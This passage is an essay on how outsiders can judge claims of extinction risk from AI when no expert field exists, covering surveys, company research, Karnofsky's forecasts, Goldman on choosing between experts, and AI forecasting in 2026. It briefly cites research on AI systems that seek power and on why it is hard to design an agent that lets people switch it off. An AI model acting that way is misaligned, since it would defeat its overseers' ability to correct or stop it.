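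An outsider should therefore estimate separately how much attention each of the two questions has received. More than a thousand papers appear each year, so somebody has probably looked at any obvious way to make today's models follow instructions better. The chance that somebody has carefully checked a given step in the argument for extinction risk could be much lower.

### Economists and philosophers

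The argument for extinction also depends on questions outside computer science, and conference counts provide little evidence of whether other disciplines have taken them up. Economists and philosophers have published on the subject.

Economists have mostly asked how much risk would be worth taking. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) examines the choice between growth and existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a planner acting for society's benefit should accept in return for faster growth. In a simple example with invented figures, advanced AI would make everyone's future 25 per cent more valuable if it went well and worthless if it went badly. The planner should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the gain is only 5 per cent, because extra income does little for people who are already rich, the limit falls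 to just under 5 per cent.

This calculation shows what to do about a given risk, but somebody else has to estimate the risk. Economists have good tools for comparing gains and losses but no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a machine. Their silence on that question looks more like a lack of method than a judgement that the danger is small.

Philosophers came to the subject early. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom, who both worked at Oxford's philosophy faculty, reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013. The experts gave about a one-in-three chance that superhuman AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. In 2022 Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument that AI will seek power into steps and put a probability on each. In *Philosophical Studies*, Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about why it is hard to design an agent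 that lets people switch it off, and David Thorstad has argued that the case for explosive self-improvement is weak. Outsiders can check such work, including the criticism, in a way they can't check a survey answer.

Philosophers can show that a conclusion doesn't follow or depends on a doubtful assumption, but they can't discover by reasoning alone what goals a trained system will have. Machine learning researchers can experiment on such systems, but few of them are trained to forecast how institutions would respond to a dangerous one. Each discipline can therefore do its own part competently and leave others to estimate the overall probability. Chemists and biologists did this with mirror life, when each field had half of the evidence.

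In the surveys, 70 per cent of participants in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. They seem to think that someone should do more of this work, without seeing it as their own job. Some researchers have no doubt considered the overall question and found it unpromising, but the surveys don't suggest that this is the usual reason for not working on it.

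### Work inside companies

A good deal of the research comes from the companies that build the systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers from a group of AI companies and a group of academic institutions from January 2020 to March 2025, crediting each institution for its share of a paper's authors. The companies accounted for 255 papers on safety and reliability, or 37 per cent of the two groups' total, and the academic institutions for 438. The companies' share of all papers on generative AI was 29 per cent. Their safety research concentrated on alignment and testing models, and paid less attention to what happens after a product's release.

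Company researchers can examine models that nobody else can access, so they may detect problems that academics would miss. But their employers decide what they can publish, and gain from showing that a problem is under control. So if a company publishes nothing about a danger in its own models, outsiders can infer little from that.

Companies' warnings are harder to interpret. Critics suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, but some insiders say companies understate the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers use milder language with the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar later warnings from people at Anthropic,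 DeepMind and OpenAI, and Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) describes growing alarm in the industry.

Someone who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning is probably sincere. But these companies, like a new field, may attract people who already took the danger seriously, so ten warnings from one company are much weaker evidence than ten from people who had never met.

Most specialists in AI risk work outside the companies building the most advanced AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 of them, and of those who named a type of employer, 45 per cent worked at universities, 24 per cent at other research organisations and only 4 per cent at those companies. But a university post does not guarantee independence. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for early work on mirror life, also helped fund the AI surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023.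 AI Impacts replies that it could easily find money for this kind of work and had no need to please anyone, and that it used much of the money to pay participants, to reduce bias.

Findings are more reassuring when two groups with opposite leanings share them. AI Impacts has a long-standing interest in extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues think it is too prominent in the public debate. Both asked AI researchers to assess a list of possible harms, and the spread of false information ranked highest in both surveys.

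## What an outsider can do before a field exists

Machine learning researchers, economists and philosophers each study part of the case for catastrophe from AI, but nobody has the job of judging the whole. Holden Karnofsky faced a similar gap in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know when AI might transform the world because the answer would affect which grants to make, but he could not get an answer from any discipline. He argued that people should take the best available forecasts seriously anyway, and set out the case against doing so with some sympathy.

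### The argument for not waiting

Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of it by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, which could make this the most important century for humanity. His case for acting on such estimates without an expert consensus has five premises.

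1. No field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive, so no consensus exists for or against his forecast.
2. AI researchers cannot fill the gap by themselves, because building AI and forecasting it are different activities.
3. A mature field could take decades to form, and the technology might arrive first.
4. If the argument has a flaw, taking it seriously is the best way to find out. Karnofsky cites Cunningham's Law, that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.
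5. People who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to act on a true warning.

He concluded that someone who has examined the argument as far as is practical should not dismiss it if their only remaining objection is the lack of consensus.

Karnofsky also doubted that the subject would ever suit a university department. Forecasting AI is more like predicting who will win an election than like political science, which studies how governments and voters affect each other. This seems right, so the gap could persist even if every existing discipline were doing its own work well.

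His imaginary sceptic finds the claim wild and thinks that people who believe they live in the most important century may be deluding themselves, even if they are clever and have charts to support their story. The sceptic adds that the few people discussing the claim are alike and talk mostly to one another, and that ordinary readers cannot trust their own judgement of the arguments. The sceptic therefore wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

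Karnofsky says he has felt this way himself, and he disputes only the demand to wait. The worry about a closed circle applies to his own evidence. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* points out that six of the nine pieces in his summary table were analyses from Open Philanthropy. He disclosed the connection, but the nine pieces are weaker evidence when most of them come from one organisation.

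### How well the premises hold up

A 2022 tournament on long-term risks has since partly tested Karnofsky's doubts about AI researchers. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so knowing a subject gave no general advantage in forecasting it. But the institute also reported that participants had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Karnofsky was probably right that AI researchers should not be the only forecasters, but it would be a mistake to leave them out of forecasts about AI.

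Waiting for a field to form could take a long time. The technology fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied took a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining. A forecasting field that started in 2021 and grew at that pace would reach that point in 2039, and Karnofsky saw a better than one in ten chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2036. This argument is partly circular, because the urgency comes from the forecast in dispute. Somebody who gives early arrival a chance of one in ten thousand has little reason to hurry, but anyone who thinks Karnofsky might be roughly right does have a reason, even if they think he is probably wrong.

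Karnofsky's appeal to Cunningham's Law supports less than he wants. Attention attracts critics, and his own essays attracted several, but it also attracts money and recruits, and the recruits may have stopped looking for flaws. A specialist who finds the idea silly may not want to spend weeks explaining why, especially to people who seem unlikely to change their minds. Supporters of a claim can get much of the benefit of criticism by publishing a precise version and paying critics to attack it, without first making the claim influential.

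People who wait for consensus miss early warnings, almost by definition, but they also avoid responding to false ones. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 ignored warnings are correct. Always waiting means missing those 20 and avoiding 980 needless responses. Finding the 20 is worth 980 needless responses if each takes a day's reading, but not if each means closing an industry. The missed warnings are therefore a good reason to reject waiting as a rule for every kind of response, but they don't justify any particular response.

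### Anyone can say that no field exists

The main objection to Karnofsky's approach is that a crank could use it too. Someone who believes that wind farms are slowing the Earth's rotation can truthfully say that no university has a department for the question. Almost any strange claim is too new or too odd to have its own experts, so the lack of a field cannot distinguish a neglected danger from nonsense.

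However, the lack of a field only removes one argument against a claim and does not make the claim more likely, because silence from people who never looked has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who reasonably gave the wind-farm theory a one-in-a-billion chance before noticing the silence should still give it that chance afterwards. Karnofsky's estimates therefore have to be justified by the reports behind them.

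It also helps to break a claim into parts. The wind-farm theory is about energy and momentum, so a physicist could probably refute it quickly. The lack of a special department matters only for the parts that existing fields can't answer. Karnofsky wrote that his claims contradicted no expert consensus, unlike most crank theories.

A claim can also pass that test by being too vague to contradict anything. *The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"* complains that Karnofsky's claims are vague and seem to shift. This complaint is more plausible for "the most important century" than for the reports he relied on. One of them examined whether the world economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some time before 2100, a possibility specific enough for an economist to dispute.

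The objection is partly right. There are far more strange claims than anyone could investigate, and a rich believer can pay for enough research to make a bad idea look respectable. Outsiders have to choose which claims to investigate, and it is sensible to begin with those that would take little time or money to check, whose possible harm is large, and whose proposed mechanism is specific enough for a specialist to reject.

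### Whom to believe

The specialists who answer may disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two of them, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice can use.

- Arguments: a novice cannot check the technical claims, but may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers back. A well-coached speaker can fake this.
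- Agreement: other experts may side with one of the two.
- Appraisals: degrees, posts and other experts' ratings show who has mastered the field.
- Interests: one side may gain from its conclusion. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies sponsored.
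- Track records: one expert may have been right more often.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who watches several such predictions come true has good evidence that the person making them is an expert, even if the novice never learns astronomy.

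Two of the five sources of evidence, credentials and agreement among experts, are much weaker when there is no field. There are no degrees in the new subject, and a degree in a neighbouring one may mislead. Agreement is unreliable because the few people who discuss a new danger have often learned about it from one another. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof of it makes an illegitimate assumption. Coady accepts that relying on the number of experts who agree is often a bad idea, so on either view a novice should find out how the second expert reached the conclusion.

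An outsider can investigate the interests of the people making claims as easily in a new subject as in an old one. The outsider can also assess their arguments, if somebody can persuade both sides to write them down. Track records take longer to accumulate, but forecasters who make claims about 2060 can also make claims about next year, which the outsider can check much sooner.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem. This may be good advice for a reader who only wants to know what is true and can wait, but it is less useful to an official who must decide this year whether to fund an experiment.

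### Do experts owe everyone an answer?

Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that laypeople can trust experts only if they see the experts respond to objections, including bad ones, because laypeople cannot tell which objections are bad. He thinks this applies to scientists too, since each is a layperson outside a very narrow specialism.

Levy replies that seeing the responses would not help, since laypeople cannot judge those either. Experts may therefore ignore objections that are irrelevant, careless or made in bad faith, and the public can trust reliable experts to take up the good ones. Levy concedes that people cannot tell from their own reasoning whether they are right to dismiss an objection. Exactly the same reasoning may lead one person to dismiss a bad objection to good science and another to dismiss a good objection to bad science.

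Levy is more persuasive than Joshi about established sciences, but before a field exists there may be no reliable experts to trust. Nobody could have relied on immunologists in 2019 to deal with good arguments about mirror bacteria, because the arguments had not reached them. In such cases Joshi's demand for an explicit answer is reasonable, at least for claims that have passed a first check.

Levy's point about judging responses still applies, but an outsider can learn something from a specialist's answer without being able to judge its quality. The outsider can usually tell whether the specialist had thought about the question before, which step of the argument they reject, and whether they will say so in writing.

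### Asking the people who have said nothing

Karnofsky and his colleagues began by talking to AI researchers, economists and others, but learned little because their own arguments, mostly picked up from other people, were too vague for anyone to criticize. They then spent several years writing technical reports, each with claims that a particular discipline could check, and commissioned reviews. Neuroscientists commented on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, and machine learning researchers on how much it would cost to train an AI system of that size. Economists reviewed the report on explosive growth.

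In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones called that report balanced but thought growth of 30 per cent very unlikely. Another economist objected that the report had moved too easily from productivity to output. If technology made each hour of work 30 per cent more productive every year, and a third of the gain went into wages, a worker's pay would double every seven years. Many people would then work less or retire at 35, and total output might hardly rise. This economist put the chance of explosive growth at about zero for output and perhaps 20 per cent for productivity, even if AI could replace people in every task.

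The report's author replied that billions of people are still poor and would want to buy much more. The economist agreed that this was a good counterargument. An outsider who knows no economics can learn from the exchange that the dispute was partly about how people would behave once rich, and that engineers' opinions would not settle it.

Reviewers from separate disciplines can miss errors in how the parts of an argument fit together. A neuroscientist may approve the estimate for the brain and a computer scientist the estimate for training, while neither asks whether matching the brain's computation would be enough to match its abilities. Some reviewers therefore need to read the whole argument. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether AI will seek power. Twenty-one took part, so each review cost about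 $11,000, which is a lot for a private citizen but very little for a government.

The choice of reviewers can distort the result. *Concerns over EA's Possible Neglect of Experts* includes the suggestion that Open Philanthropy probably chose people who were interested enough to engage carefully, which rules out many specialists. Reviewers also have reasons to be polite when they know that the client will pay them and publish their names. An academic economist who reviewed Carlsmith's report declined to publish the review in the format Open Philanthropy used for the others. It would help to invite some specialists at random, offer them anonymity, and record how many decline and why.

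Clients can also ignore the reviews they pay for. Karnofsky wrote that his hypothesis had survived the reviews and that he believed it more strongly than before. Thorstad notes that not all of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were enthusiastic and that the organization did not always act on their reviews. Other readers have argued over whether certain reviewers rejected the conclusions or only objected to their false precision. Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews, so outsiders can read the criticism themselves instead of relying on Karnofsky's summary.

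### What different answers are worth

Suppose an outsider thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and asks a specialist about it. The table gives made-up probabilities for four possible answers.

| Answer | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I considered this, and here is the flaw" | 5% | 25% | 2.2% |
| A quick dismissal without a specific reason | 20% | 25% | 8.2% |
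| "I had not thought of that" | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| "I have examined it and cannot find a flaw" | 35% | 10% | 28% |

If a specialist says "I had not thought of that", an outsider whose estimate is still 10 per cent should leave it there, because a specialist is about as likely to have overlooked a false danger as a real one. But an outsider who had lowered the estimate because of the field's silence should raise it again. In the earlier example, an outsider who could not tell whether a field was attentive lowered the estimate from 10 to 6.5 per cent. If specialists then say that the question is new to them, the estimate should return to about 9.7 per cent.

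If a specialist quickly dismisses the risk, an outsider should ask which step of the argument fails. Specialists may change their minds when they look more closely, as the immunologist Timothy Hand did about mirror bacteria. If a specialist says "I had not thought of that", the outsider should also ask them to examine the argument. The group that tried to refute the mirror-bacteria hypothesis learned most from specialists who went on to look for a flaw.

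Goldman's point about agreement affects how to count the replies. If two specialists work separately and neither finds a flaw, the estimate rises from 10 to 58 per cent. If the second reads the first one's review and simply goes along with it, the estimate should stay at the 28 per cent reached after the first review. Reviewers should therefore write their comments before seeing anyone else's.

### Acting before the verdict

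Even a well-run review may leave the question open for years. In *Expert Judgment and Epistemic Diversity*, the philosopher Dunja Šešelja (2026) argues that experts should distinguish between accepting a hypothesis and finding it worth pursuing. A hypothesis with little direct evidence can still deserve investigation because it is easy to test or because something similar has proved true elsewhere.

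Her example is the spread of COVID-19 through the air. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) treated this route as a minor concern, partly because nobody had managed to grow the virus from air samples. But an earlier coronavirus had spread through the air, researchers had found the new one in airborne particles in a laboratory, and other experiments were feasible. In July, 239 scientists urged the WHO to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO acknowledged in October that such particles transmit the virus, and first used the word "airborne" in its reports in December 2021.

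The WHO had taken a position, so this was a dispute rather than a silence. It still shows how waiting for proof can do harm, because people could have opened windows and worn masks indoors in the meantime, and stopped if the hypothesis had turned out to be wrong. But Šešelja picked a case in which the dissenters were right, so it does not show how often early precautions prove unnecessary.

An outsider can decide whether to take a precaution now or wait by comparing its cost with the damage it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a danger would do $10 billion of damage, and a precaution would prevent a tenth of that, or $1 billion. If the precaution costs $20 million, it is worth taking, on average, when the danger has more than a 2 per cent chance of being real. An outsider who puts the chance at 10 per cent need not wait for experts to reach a verdict. If the precaution costs $500 million,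 the chance has to exceed 50 per cent, so it makes sense to pay for reviews first.

The risk of waiting depends on how soon the harm could come. If a real danger has a 5 per cent chance of striking in any year, it has a 23 per cent chance of striking within five years and a 60 per cent chance within 18, the median time new fields took to mature. If an outsider thinks the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, the chance that it strikes while they wait is 2.3 per cent over five years and 6 per cent over 18.

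Calculations like these are easy to abuse. A crank can make almost any precaution look worthwhile by claiming that the damage would be $10 trillion, so the damage figure needs as much scrutiny as the probability. The safest early steps are those that also produce evidence, such as paying immunologists to test mirror molecules. The others should have an end date, because people who run a temporary programme may not want to close it.

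*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, recommends deciding in advance what would prompt a change of plan. Its triggers include an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks without help and the automation of more than half of AI research. The paper points out that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Anyone who prefers to wait can likewise decide in advance what result would end the wait.

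### AI forecasting in 2026

In 2021, Karnofsky could not find a field of AI forecasting, and he knew of no job or credential that would have justified calling someone an expert in it. That field now partly exists. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and other data, and Metaculus collects forecasts from the public. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have also surveyed people about what would happen if AI sped up its own development, and METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes eight of them as "AI forecasting domain experts".

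Some researchers in the field survey experts or run prediction markets, while others extrapolate from trends in computing power and test scores or write detailed scenarios. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's measurements to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Its forecasters had moved their dates slightly earlier, and they intend to publish regular updates.

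Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its academic partners asked 69 leading economists to forecast AI's economic effects, along with 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of 339 experts, which it launched in November 2025 and plans to question for three years. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's early results, contained an error about the framing of a survey question. A critic writing as titotal explained the mistake, and the institute revised its report. Researchers in a healthy field correct their work in this way, but here the correction depended on an outsider who read the report closely.

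Sarma and colleagues still call the forecasting infrastructure immature, in a report drafted largely by language models under human direction. Forecasters have few past predictions to learn from, and AI systems often reach the top scores on leading tests within two years. Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for example, the typical researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. A year earlier, the date for full automation had been 2164.

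Forecasts from surveys, markets and computing trends have all moved towards earlier dates since 2021, which is to Karnofsky's credit, but this shift doesn't yet show that he was right. His sceptic asked for a consensus among hundreds of experts who criticise one another. The experts and some of the criticism now exist, but people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely.

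Forecasters are starting to build track records. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* revisited, for the first time, a question from the panel's first round, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The panel also forecast how METR's measurements would change in the near term, and anyone can soon check those forecasts, long before the ones about 2040.
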